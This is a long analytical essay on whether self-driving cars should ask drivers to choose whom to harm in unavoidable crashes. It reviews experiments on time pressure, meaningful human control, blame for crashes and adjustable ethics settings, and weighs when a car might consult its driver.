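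Half of the participants faced five pedestrians crossing in front of the car and one approaching from the left. Only 43 per cent steered left and hit the one, while 57 per cent drove straight into the five. The other half faced the same five pedestrians, but the lane on the left was empty. Ten of these 16 drivers avoided the group and six hit it.

Those six drivers can hardly have been expressing a moral preference. If only about 60 per cent of drivers can notice an empty lane and steer into it within 2 seconds, the 43 per cent in the dilemma looks quite high. It could mean that most of the drivers who could steer away from the group did so, even though this meant hitting someone else. But with 16 drivers in each condition, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 69 per cent in the dilemma and from 35 to 83 per cent with the empty lane.

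Samuel and colleagues conclude that 2 seconds is too short for drivers to make the choice they would make with more time. They compare their results with an earlier virtual-reality experiment, in which 89 per cent of participants diverted a trolley from five people to one. Pulling a switch is much easier than steering a car out of fog, so the task probably explains some of the difference between the results. Samuel and colleagues also did not measure steering or braking, which could have shown which drivers tried to swerve but were too late.

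Other evidence from the experiment suggests that a difference in values does not explain whom the drivers hit. Drivers who hit the five and drivers who hit the one agreed about equally strongly that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. The eye-tracking data showed no increase in how often drivers looked to the sides once the pedestrians appeared, though they would have looked more often if they were comparing alternatives.

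People find the task easier when they only have to say whether the car should change lanes. In *Ethics or Self-Preservation?*, Kaul and Yamani asked online participants to monitor a simulated automated car and intervene if they thought it should move over. When five bollards stood ahead, participants intervened about 96 per cent of the time, whether the other lane was empty or contained one bollard. This result fits both explanations, because people would change lanes in both cases if they compared the number of bollards in each lane or if they only avoided what was straight ahead.

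### Reacting first and choosing afterwards

A takeover can include both a reflex and a judgement. For a master's thesis, *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, Moran (2024) had 36 people take over from a simulated self-driving car. Two pedestrians stepped into the road, one on each side, when the car was 35 metres away, or about 3 seconds at its effective speed. Labels above their heads identified them as, for example, a terrorist, a judge or an orphan. Moran had sorted the labels into three levels, using earlier research on how much people value the lives of different kinds of people. The brake worked at half strength so that participants could not easily stop.

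The theory behind that research predicts that people react faster when the two values are further apart. Participants' first reactions did not follow this pattern, but they tended to hit the pedestrian labelled with the lower value, and did so more consistently when the difference was greater. In some trials, they first braked or steered towards the middle of the road, and only later chose which pedestrian to hit. They also strongly tended to stay in their current lane.

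If Moran's participants are typical, the takeover time can end before the driver has chosen between the victims, so a car that treats her first touch of the wheel as her answer could act on a choice she hasn't made.

The experiment shows that people can act on a preference about victims within a few seconds, but the conditions were very favourable. Participants knew emergencies were coming, faced twelve of them and could read each pedestrian's description. Several said it felt like a video game. The statistical analysis also treats more than 300 trials from 36 people as if they were independent, which exaggerates how certain the results are.

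People make more mistakes when they have only a second to choose. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people wore a virtual-reality headset and used two keys to change lanes. Objects, animals or people blocked the lanes ahead, and participants had either 1 or 4 seconds to decide which to hit. In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the obstacle was clearly an error. Participants made this error in 2.8 per cent of such trials with 4 seconds and 12 per cent with 1 second. A random key press would be wrong half the time, so about a quarter of the 1-second choices may have been guesses.

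Choices were also less consistent when participants had 1 second, although Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether preferences had become less clear or people had made more errors. Participants were reluctant to change lanes only when they had 4 seconds. The researchers suggest that people with time to think may prefer not to intervene. A driver who stays in her lane may therefore have run out of time or decided not to intervene, and the car could not tell which from the steering alone.

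### Written dilemmas with a time limit

Research on time pressure and moral choice began with written dilemmas. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, people first have a quick emotional reaction to a dilemma and then reason about it more slowly. The emotional reaction tends to reject harming one person to save several, but reasoning can override it. If the theory is right, people in a hurry would make fewer utilitarian choices, meaning those that harm the fewest people.

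Suter and Hertwig tested how time pressure affects moral choices in *Time and moral judgment* (2011), which Sütfeld and colleagues summarise. Participants had to either answer within 8 seconds or think for 3 minutes first. In the dilemmas with the strongest emotional conflict, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people, those with 8 seconds gave fewer utilitarian answers. In a second experiment with no time limit, participants told to answer intuitively also gave fewer utilitarian answers to these dilemmas than those told to deliberate.

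*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of moral choices about automated cars. In the first, participants saw pictures of a car that had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian, and chose what it should be programmed to do. Those told to answer in under 5 seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent of those who had 30 seconds. Time pressure seems to have strengthened a simple rule against hitting pedestrians. Neither option was more utilitarian, since each killed one person.

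The size of this effect is uncertain because Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the fast group or too quickly in the slow group. If people who think slowly also have different preferences, these exclusions could create a difference between the groups. The seventh study avoided the problem by enforcing the time limits on 128 people in a Danish laboratory. Time pressure again reduced the odds of sacrificing pedestrians, but by only 29 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the first study.

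A more recent experiment found no reliable effect of time pressure. Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, asked 185 people to imagine being the passenger in an automated car that could sacrifice either them or three people crossing the road. After reading each of three dilemmas, one group had to answer within 7 seconds, another had to wait at least 60 seconds, and a third could answer at any time. On average, the hurried group sacrificed the passenger in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 55 per cent in the delayed group and 59 per cent in the free group. These differences are in the opposite direction to the dual-process prediction, but they could easily be due to chance.

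The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of time pressure. With limited staff and no funding, the team planned for 180 participants, which gave them a 60 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected if it existed. Converted roughly into percentages, the confidence interval runs from about 8 points less self-sacrifice under time pressure than with free timing to about 20 points more. A large drop therefore looks unlikely in these dilemmas, but a small drop or a substantial rise is still possible.

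The team also compared statistical models and found the data 3.6 times as probable if time had no effect as under an alternative model in which it did. Someone who had considered the two equally likely would now be about 78 per cent confident that time had no effect. That figure depends on the effect size assumed in the alternative, and a separate test of whether the effects were small enough to ignore was inconclusive. Dalla Bona and colleagues found much larger differences between people, which accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in answers.

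Even a much larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about driving, because the 7 seconds began only after participants had read the dilemma, and a driver would have at most 4.5 seconds even on a dry motorway.

### Why written and driven choices may differ

Someone reading a written dilemma knows who is in danger and what each option will do, but a driver has to work this out while the car is moving and may not even notice a bus. Two drivers with the same values could therefore choose differently because only one of them knew the facts.

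The driver also has to carry out her choice. Someone reading about the dilemma only has to select an option, but a driver who decides to spare the larger group may turn the wheel too late. A late reaction counts as a choice to hit whichever group is in the driver's lane, so late reactions make drivers look utilitarian when the smaller group is there.

Researchers also often ask different questions. Pradhan and colleagues asked which response was most ethical, and Frank and colleagues asked how a car should be programmed. Neither question is the same as asking participants what they would do, because people may admit that they would protect themselves while believing that they shouldn't.

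Realism can also change the choice, and not always in the direction the driving studies suggest. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment on the bridge dilemma in which about 10 per cent of participants endorsed the push when they read about it, but up to 70 per cent pushed in virtual reality. One explanation is that readers focus on the act of pushing, while people in virtual reality focus on those about to die. Because the gap between stated and actual choices can go either way, a carmaker could not correct for it by adding a few percentage points to a survey result.

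### What a decisive experiment would need

The most important requirement is to swap the victims while keeping the road the same. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers steer left when one pedestrian is on the left and five are on the right, and 60 per cent still steer left when the groups change places. Most of the steering would be habit, and only the 10-point difference would show that drivers were responding to who was there. Some drivers should also be given an empty lane, as in Samuel and colleagues' study, to show how many can react in time.

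Researchers should start timing when the victims become visible and give separate groups of drivers perhaps 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The brakes should work but be unable to prevent the crash. Each driver should face only one emergency, because a second would no longer be a surprise. Afterwards, the researchers should ask each driver what she noticed, and only then tell her what was there. Steering and eye-tracking records would help distinguish her first reaction from her eventual choice.

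To measure the gap between what drivers say they would choose and what they choose at the wheel, the same drivers would need to answer a written version with identical options. Half should answer it some weeks before the drive, among unrelated questions, and half afterwards, in case one answer influences the other.

All this requires far more than 16 people. If the gap in Pradhan and colleagues' study is as large as it appeared, a study of about 60 drivers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two groups, such as 55 and 65 per cent, would take roughly 370 drivers in each group.

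A study should also test drivers who have been doing something else while the car drove itself, and in some trials the car should ask them to choose. In the simulator studies described here, drivers had to respond to an emergency, but the car never asked them whom to spare.

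## Reasons for and against leaving the choice to the driver

The risk of a poor, hurried answer does not by itself settle whether a car should ask its driver. Doctors need a patient's consent even when they expect her to decide badly, because the decision is hers. A driver might have a similar right to choose when harm is unavoidable. She might also know something the car does not, and if she chooses, a person can be held responsible for the outcome.

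### What the driver knows and what she has a right to decide

A driver can know things that sensors miss, such as that her passenger is pregnant or that children play behind a particular hedge after school. Aviation has a procedure for using such knowledge. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes collision avoidance systems that steer aircraft apart when they come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots leave the manoeuvre to the system by default, but they can override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

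An airline pilot has trained for emergencies and is already at the controls, but a driver who has been reading would usually still be working out where the other cars were when the crash happened. She could have told the car before setting off about anything she already knew, such as a pregnancy. Her knowledge therefore matters mainly in slow emergencies, such as a long slide on ice, when she has time to look around. Even then, the car's radar may detect more than she can see in fog or darkness.

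A driver has a claim to decide about her own life even if the car has better information than she does. Adults may ride motorcycles or refuse operations, and others have to respect those choices even if they think them unwise. If the driver is alone in the car and both available options would injure only her, it seems right to follow her preference. But her claim does not extend to decisions about other people's lives.

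The wish for someone to answer for the outcome comes mainly from the people who get hurt. If the car chooses and a pedestrian dies, the family may have nobody they can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and asking the driver would seem to close it.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans, not algorithms, to keep control of decisions to kill, but they had no detailed account of what such control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built one from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Under their account, a system must meet two conditions.

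The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow. The software was tracking the snow rather than the animals, and would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

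Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case that fails this condition, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A carmaker could create the same problem if its engineers knew that drivers could not answer in two seconds, while drivers accepted the responsibility because they believed the car would give them enough time.

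These conditions do not require the car to ask the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in the loop without having control, for instance if she only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. A human also does not have to decide at the last moment, because people can exercise control earlier and from a distance, through the design of the system and the rules for its use.

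Hurried drivers may also fail the tracking condition. If a driver steers left no matter which pedestrians are there, her choice does not track who is in danger, even when she happens to hit the smaller group. The experiment proposed in the previous section, which swaps the pedestrians, would test for this. A rule that engineers write carefully and for which a named person accepts responsibility could satisfy both conditions without consulting the driver.

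The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should track the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions among road users, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A carmaker that met both conditions for such control would therefore still have to show that its rule was fair.

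### The people outside the car

In the oncoming-car case, the driver would choose between a head-on crash for herself and a serious risk to a pedestrian. This conflict of interest is a reason not to let her decide, just as judges may not hear cases in which they are parties. Drivers of ordinary cars have the same conflict, but there is no practical way to take the decision away from them. The maker of an automated car could set a rule instead, although its rule may favour the occupant because she is the customer. The objection therefore supports a public rule more than one set by a carmaker.

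The pedestrian has agreed to neither the driver's judgement nor the carmaker's. But a rule written in advance can at least be public, open to challenge and the same for everyone, while a driver's choice depends on who is in the car that day.

A rule may also be justifiable to people who never consented to it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on her risks when the decision is made, not on what later happens to her. A glued-in windscreen may delay a crash victim's rescue, but fitting it was still in her interest if it lowered her overall risk. They use this argument to defend automated cars in general, provided that no identifiable group faces a higher risk. The same argument would give the pedestrian a reason to accept a crash rule that lowered her risk. It would be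 much harder to show her that she benefits from each driver's personal judgement.

### The duty to intervene

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also think the state may require the user of an automated car to watch the road and intervene to prevent accidents, provided that this makes the roads safer and the user has a real chance to foresee the danger and react. They doubt that the user would have that chance in a car that drives at least as well as the average person. German cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. At 15,000 kilometres a year, that is roughly one every 97 years, and few people could stay alert for such a rare event.

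Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a form of defamation to blame a user for a death she had no real chance to prevent. They draw on the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch, who argue that when the state convicts someone, it tells the public that the person did wrong, so it must get this right. A duty to intervene may be acceptable while the technology is immature, but not once people can no longer intervene effectively. The duty would also prevent blind people and others who cannot take over from using the cars.

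This argument also applies to a car that asks its driver whom to spare. She would only have to choose who suffers the harm, not prevent it, but if she had no time to choose, it would still be false to say she did. In the city, a distracted driver would usually not even have a hand on the wheel before the impact. A carmaker could reply that she has no duty to answer and that the car will decide if she stays silent. Even without that duty, a record would show that the car had asked her and she had not responded.

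Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that users share the costs of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose a similar risk on others. They reject blaming the individual whose car crashes, because she did nothing other users did not do and was simply unlucky. Victims can then receive compensation without the state having to find a driver to blame. This would not explain to a bereaved family why the car acted as it did, but the people who wrote the rule could explain that better than the driver.

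### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold someone responsible who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

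A car that asked its driver to choose could create such a zone even if its designers only wanted to respect her. They would have decided which options to offer and how long to wait, but she would be the last person involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm, who traces responsibility back to the captain because he created the dilemma. A carmaker is less culpable than the captain because it did not send the oncoming vehicle across the line, but it did choose to make the driver take part in the decision.

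Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants to rate blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100 in hypothetical crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, participants gave the human about 17 more points of blame than the machine in the first study, of 786 people, and again in a second, of 382. For identical mistakes, a machine acting as the primary driver also received less blame when a human was supposed to correct it (57) than when another machine was (68). This is strong evidence that a human supervisor reduces the blame placed on the machine, at least among people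 who read about a crash.

The effect was much weaker in the study closest to a no-win scenario, in which 389 participants read about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five. When the human and the machine both wrongly let the car hit the five, the human received only 3.6 points more than the machine. Two further studies, with 375 and 2,000 participants, found gaps of 10.7 and 2.6 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. None of these cars asked the driver to choose, and people might blame a driver more for a recorded answer than for failing to intervene.

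*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of the same research, reports that participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the human was more capable does not explain why they blamed her more. They also assigned some blame to the user of a fully automated car, who had no part in the decision, so taking the choice away from the driver would not clear her completely. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research by Zhai and colleagues, who found that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because the humans seem to have less control. A question on the dashboard would probably make the driver seem more in control, even if she had no time to answer it.

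### Whether drivers want the car to decide

There is some reason to think a driver would feel better if the car decided. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel on a careful driver who hits a child he could not have seen. The driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. A driver who had chosen the victim might well reproach herself, even if no one could have chosen better.

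Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Driver off the Hook?*, examined how people react to a car's moral decisions. Thirty-three people from a university, aged 27 on average, spent eight minutes in a simulated automated car. They then sat at a computer and saw still images of a dilemma in which a child ran into the road while a truck approached and an elderly person walked along the pavement. Each participant saw four outcomes, in which the car killed the participant, the elderly person or the child, or stopped safely.

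After each outcome, participants rated their emotions from 1 to 5 and their well-being from 1 to 7. They clearly felt worse when the car killed someone. Average well-being was 4.6 when the car stopped safely, 2.7 when it killed the elderly person and 2.3 when it killed either the child or the participant. Among the fatal outcomes, sadness, anger and fear were all highest when the child died and lowest when the participant died, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

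Another limitation is that the well-being score partly measures participants' opinion of the car, because the questions asked whether using it would improve their lives. More importantly, no participant made the decision, so the study cannot show whether people feel relieved when the car makes it for them. Testing for relief would require a second group who chose between the same outcomes themselves.

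Drivers seem willing to let a car take control when this prevents a crash. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, had 24 people drive a simulator by hand to a junction, where a police car crossed at high speed. The automation took over without warning, braking and steering to avoid it. Of the 24 drivers, 23 said they would want this function in their own car. Nearly all of them also wanted a warning beforehand, although such emergencies may leave no time for one.

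Participants were much more cautious when asked in the abstract. Only eight said they would hand over control in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six preferred to drive without automation. They may have approved of the override because it prevented the crash and hurt nobody. If harm were unavoidable, the driver might be overridden and still be injured, or learn that the car had hit someone else. The study provides no evidence that drivers would accept an override with either outcome.

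### Three kinds of risk

How strong each argument is depends on who is in danger. The table assumes that the driver is alone in the car.

| Argument | Only the driver at risk | Only others at risk | Both at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For asking:** she may know more than the car | Some force, especially about her health and wishes | Weak | Weak |
| **For asking:** she may decide about her own life | Strong | Does not apply | Supports accepting risk, not passing it on |
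| **For asking:** someone should be answerable | Weak, as nobody else is harmed | Strong, but a public rule meets it better | Strong, but a public rule meets it better |
| **Against:** she has an interest in the outcome | No objection | Usually weak | Strong |
| **Against:** others have not agreed to her judgement | Does not apply | Strong | Strong |
| **Against:** she may have no real chance to choose | Some force | Strong | Strong |

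Suppose the brakes fail on an empty mountain road. The car can scrape along a rock face, which will almost certainly injure the driver, or steer into a field, where she will probably be unhurt but could die if the car rolls over. Reasonable people might choose differently, and the reason to ask her is that she is the one at risk. If there is no time for her to answer, the car has to choose, and nobody should later claim that the choice was hers. Adult passengers would have the same claim to decide about their own lives, so the driver would have no special right to choose for them.

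Now suppose the brakes fail on a steep city street, with a man crossing ahead and a cyclist in the next lane. The driver's seat belt and airbags will probably protect her either way, so she has little to gain from one choice over the other unless she knows one of the people or fears being blamed. She might be impartial, but she has no claim to decide whether the man or the cyclist gets hurt. A rule could also be impartial, and it would not leave her with the blame or the memory of having chosen.

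The oncoming-car case puts both the driver and the pedestrian at risk. The driver's right to decide about her own life allows her to accept more danger, but not to shift it to the pedestrian. A carmaker could therefore let her choose less protection than its standard rule gives her, but never more. Some drivers might want this option, since respondents chose to sacrifice the passenger in more than half of their answers to Dalla Bona and colleagues' written dilemmas.

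Even this option would need limits, because a head-on collision also endangers the people in the other vehicle. If the driver has passengers, she cannot accept the extra risk on their behalf. She would also have to make the choice before the trip, since two seconds is too short to consider it on the road.

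## When to put an ethical choice to the driver

A driver who chooses before a trip avoids the two-second limit but must decide without knowing the facts of the crash. A carmaker could consult or inform her at five moments: when she sets up the car, before a trip, when risk begins to rise, during the emergency and afterwards. As a crash approaches, she can learn more about who is in danger but has less time to decide, so different questions make sense at different moments.

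### At purchase or set-up

At set-up, the driver has time to think about principles. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a dial on which she chooses how the car should treat her life compared with other people's. The car always sacrifices its passengers to save others at the altruist end of the dial, and always protects its passengers at the egoist end. The middle setting is impartial, so the car counts all lives equally and minimises the number of deaths. If only people outside the car are in danger, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

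Because a car can only estimate a crash's outcome, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. The driver gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the person in danger by that person's probability of dying, and it chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

Suppose the driver gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's a weight of 0.4. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves, because the lower score means less weighted harm. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

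A mild preference like this changes the car's choice only in close cases, but an extreme one can change it even when the risks are very unequal. If the driver values her life 99 times as much as a pedestrian's, the car will choose certain death for the pedestrian over a 2 per cent risk of death for her.

The main argument for the dial is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape serious danger. A human driver who saves herself at a pedestrian's expense might use it, but a programmer who builds the same choice into the car is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence could apply again if the driver sets the dial, although she might still owe compensation. They doubt that it would cover the most selfish settings, and they leave the limit to legislators and courts. They also cite Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea*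 (2014) for the argument that a manufacturer who offers an illegal setting would be liable too.

The carmaker can also use this moment to explain the car's standard rule and warn that most emergencies will leave no time for questions. But the driver's answer may stay in force for years, including when someone else borrows the car, and the crash she imagines when she answers may be nothing like the real one.

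### Individual settings and the prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already objected to individual settings in an article that Contissa and colleagues cite. They argue that such settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the article, gives the article's example. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars face a dilemma in which everyone in one of them will die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that determines whose occupants die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5.

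Pan calls one of the three Johanna. The table shows her chance of dying in the dilemma under these assumptions.

| | Others' cars minimise deaths | Others' cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna's car protects its occupants** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

In the bottom left cell, only Johanna's car is selfish. She dies only when she is travelling alone (a chance of 1/3) and the other car determines the outcome (1/2), so her risk is 1/6. In both columns, the selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/6. But everyone else has the same incentive, and if everyone follows it, each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

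Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require the same setting in every car. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes their proposed rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggest that people would be tempted to choose a setting that favours themselves, since participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers.

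The argument depends heavily on everyone being equally likely to sit in any seat. Someone who always travels alone would die in every one of these dilemmas under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if every car protected its own occupants. She would have a selfish reason to vote against the rule, while people who always travel in pairs would gain from it.

Selfish settings also cause no extra deaths in this model if each car carries one person, because one of the two dies either way. This objection is weakened by the fact that the risks are rarely equal. A car that kills a pedestrian to spare its driver a 2 per cent risk of death adds 0.98 expected deaths, even with one person on each side.

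The dilemma has other solutions. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoist settings, which would make drivers less tempted to choose them but let richer drivers buy priority over pedestrians. A better one would be a dial that turned only from impartial to altruist, which would remove the bottom row of the table.

Bracanović opposes both individual and mandatory settings. He argues that individual settings let drivers use other people merely as a means to survive, while mandatory settings let the state do the same and take moral decisions away from individuals. He compares mandatory settings with the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer selects healthy people to be killed so that their organs can save others. Even someone who cared only about total welfare might reject the lottery because of the fear it would cause. The comparison is strong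 for a pedestrian on the pavement, who was safe until the car swerved, but weaker for people who were all in danger from the start.

Bracanović concludes that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. But whatever a car does without such a rule is also a policy, as Robinson and colleagues pointed out about braking.

### Before a trip

Just before a trip, the driver knows who is in the car. Contissa and colleagues suggest she might reset the dial when she has a child on board. However, an impartial car already counts the child as another life to protect. If the driver turns the dial towards egoist, the car will put her child ahead of the children on the street. It would be fairer to tell the car who is on board and leave the weights unchanged. Since the driver cannot accept extra risk on her passengers' behalf, the car can return from an altruist setting to impartial if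 any adult passenger objects or a child is on board.

The car can tell the driver how reliable its suggestions are. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which a voice told 54 participants before each drive that the system's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 per cent. Participants followed the system's suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, with a clear increase between 60 and 90 per cent. The share of suggestions they followed was still lower than the stated accuracy.

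These suggestions concerned ordinary choices, such as whether to overtake. A carmaker could measure accuracy on millions of such choices but on very few no-win scenarios. A driver who was told of "99 per cent" accuracy before setting off might wrongly assume that the figure also applied to no-win scenarios.

If the car asked a question before every trip, drivers would soon dismiss it without reading. Saving the answer avoids this, but in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a paper on cars that converse with their drivers, Feng (2026) warns that stored preferences can go out of date and that a preference is different from a capacity. For example, a driver who once asked the car to consult her in emergencies may be too sleepy to answer today.

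The route may be the most useful decision for her to make at this point. The car could tell her that one route includes 20 kilometres of two-way road where it may ask her to watch, and that another uses the motorway but takes ten minutes longer. She can understand that choice, and it affects her chance of meeting an oncoming vehicle in her lane.

### When risk begins to rise

Once the trip is under way, the car can send a monitoring request. Lu divides driving into steering, controlling speed and watching the road, and this request asks the driver to do only the last. If she has to take over a few seconds later, she will already have started to find the other vehicles.

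In Lu's pedestrian-crossing experiment, drivers took over better, trusted the system more, found it more acceptable and reported less workload when a monitoring request came before the takeover request than when the takeover request came alone. The monitoring request came about 7 seconds earlier. Participants in Lu's video experiment needed 7 to 12 seconds to judge how many cars were around them and longer to judge speeds, so a driver can be ready to brake before she is ready to compare harms.

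A car could instead display its confidence continuously. Lu notes that such displays require constant attention and that drivers easily overlook them while doing something else. Monitoring requests have the advantage of being occasional, unless false alarms make them frequent.

The message should tell the driver where to look and why. She can then take over early or ask the car to slow down. The car should not ask her whom to spare at this point, because slowing down may still prevent the harm.

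A driver's reply does not prove that she is ready to drive. Feng imagines a car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances at the road and says, "I'm ready." She may have understood the scene, or she may trust the car or want to cooperate. Even her glance is hard to interpret, because she looked only when the car told her to. Asking her which lane is open would give better evidence, but answering would take time and attention she might need for driving.

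Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if it is expected to contribute enough to the driving decision to justify the time and attention it takes. If the car would brake whatever the driver said, the question contributes nothing. The car also has to keep a safe manoeuvre available while it waits, and if the answer is ambiguous or never comes. Wording matters too, since "please look ahead" gives the driver a task and "you can continue reading" does not.

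### In the emergency

The driver can't know who is in danger until the emergency, when she has little time to use the information. Zhang and colleagues ran four studies of how people respond to a car's suggestions, including under time pressure. They first asked 315 people to rate, from −10 to 10, what they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a suggestion in three situations: avoiding a vehicle at a junction, overtaking, and choosing a route. From these ratings and the car's accuracy, they calculated two scores. The optimal perceived gain is the highest score a driver could expect, and the actual achieved gain is the expected score of her choice.

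Suppose the car signals that the driver need not avoid anything at the junction. If the car is right 90 per cent of the time, following its suggestion scores 2.1 on the average ratings and avoiding anyway scores 0.8, so following is better. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, following scores 0.1 and avoiding scores 2.4. A driver with time to think can adjust her response to the car's accuracy in this way.

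Participants did this reasonably well without a time limit. The 54 people who heard different accuracy figures gained only 15 per cent less than the optimum. Zhang and colleagues then ran a study, also with 54 people, in which the car was always 90 per cent accurate but participants had limited time. The shortfall was 24 per cent with 2.5 seconds, 38 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 49 per cent with half a second. Under time pressure, participants tended to follow the suggestion, which one described as "press what I hear", or pick the cautious option.

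A real driver would probably do worse than the participants, who had practised, answered by pressing a key, and knew how much time they would have. Their time limit also began only after the voice had finished speaking. An eight-word sentence takes about three seconds to say, which is longer than an entire emergency in a city lasts.

In the final study, Zhang and colleagues varied what they called the level of information, meaning whether three short beeps played before the suggestion. Eight people from a university campus heard the beeps in every trial, in none, or only in the kinds of trial where earlier participants had chosen badly. Their achieved gain was 79 per cent of the optimum with selective beeps, 41 per cent with constant beeps and 29 per cent with none. One participant said constant beeping made people indifferent to it.

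This is only weak evidence for selective alerts. The rate of correct decisions was only about 4 per cent higher with selective beeps than with constant ones. The result without beeps was also surprisingly low, since participants in the study with time limits had reached about half the optimum even with half a second to choose. With eight people and randomly generated trials, chance could explain much of the difference. The beeps also carried no information about the options, so the study can help decide when to alert a driver but not what information to include.

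### Messages about who will be hurt

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, tested how people respond when a message does reveal who is in danger. They surveyed 500 students in South Korea, half of whom watched a video of the scenario while the rest read a description. In the scenario, a Level 3 car was approaching a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop. One road led off a cliff, and a group of pedestrians blocked the other. The car announced which road it would take, and participants chose whether to leave the decision to the car or take over and steer down either road.

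When the car planned to drive off the cliff, 88.2 per cent chose to take over, compared with 59.4 per cent when it planned to hit the pedestrians. The table shows the full breakdown, calculated from the published percentages.

| The car's announced plan | Leave it to the car | Take over and hit the pedestrians | Take over and drive off the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the cliff | 12% | 48% | 40% |
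| Hit the pedestrians | 41% | 21% | 38% |

The car's plan affected who would have been hit, even though every participant could override it. The pedestrians would have been hit in 48 per cent of cases when the car planned to spare them and 62 per cent when it planned to hit them. Many participants also wanted to take over even when they would do what the car already planned. Ju and Kim suggest that people want control when their own lives are at risk, but prefer to leave the responsibility to the car when they are safe.

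The percentages may not carry over to real drivers. All the participants were students, almost three in ten had no driving licence, and everyone answered the cliff version first. They also had no time limit and did not have to steer.

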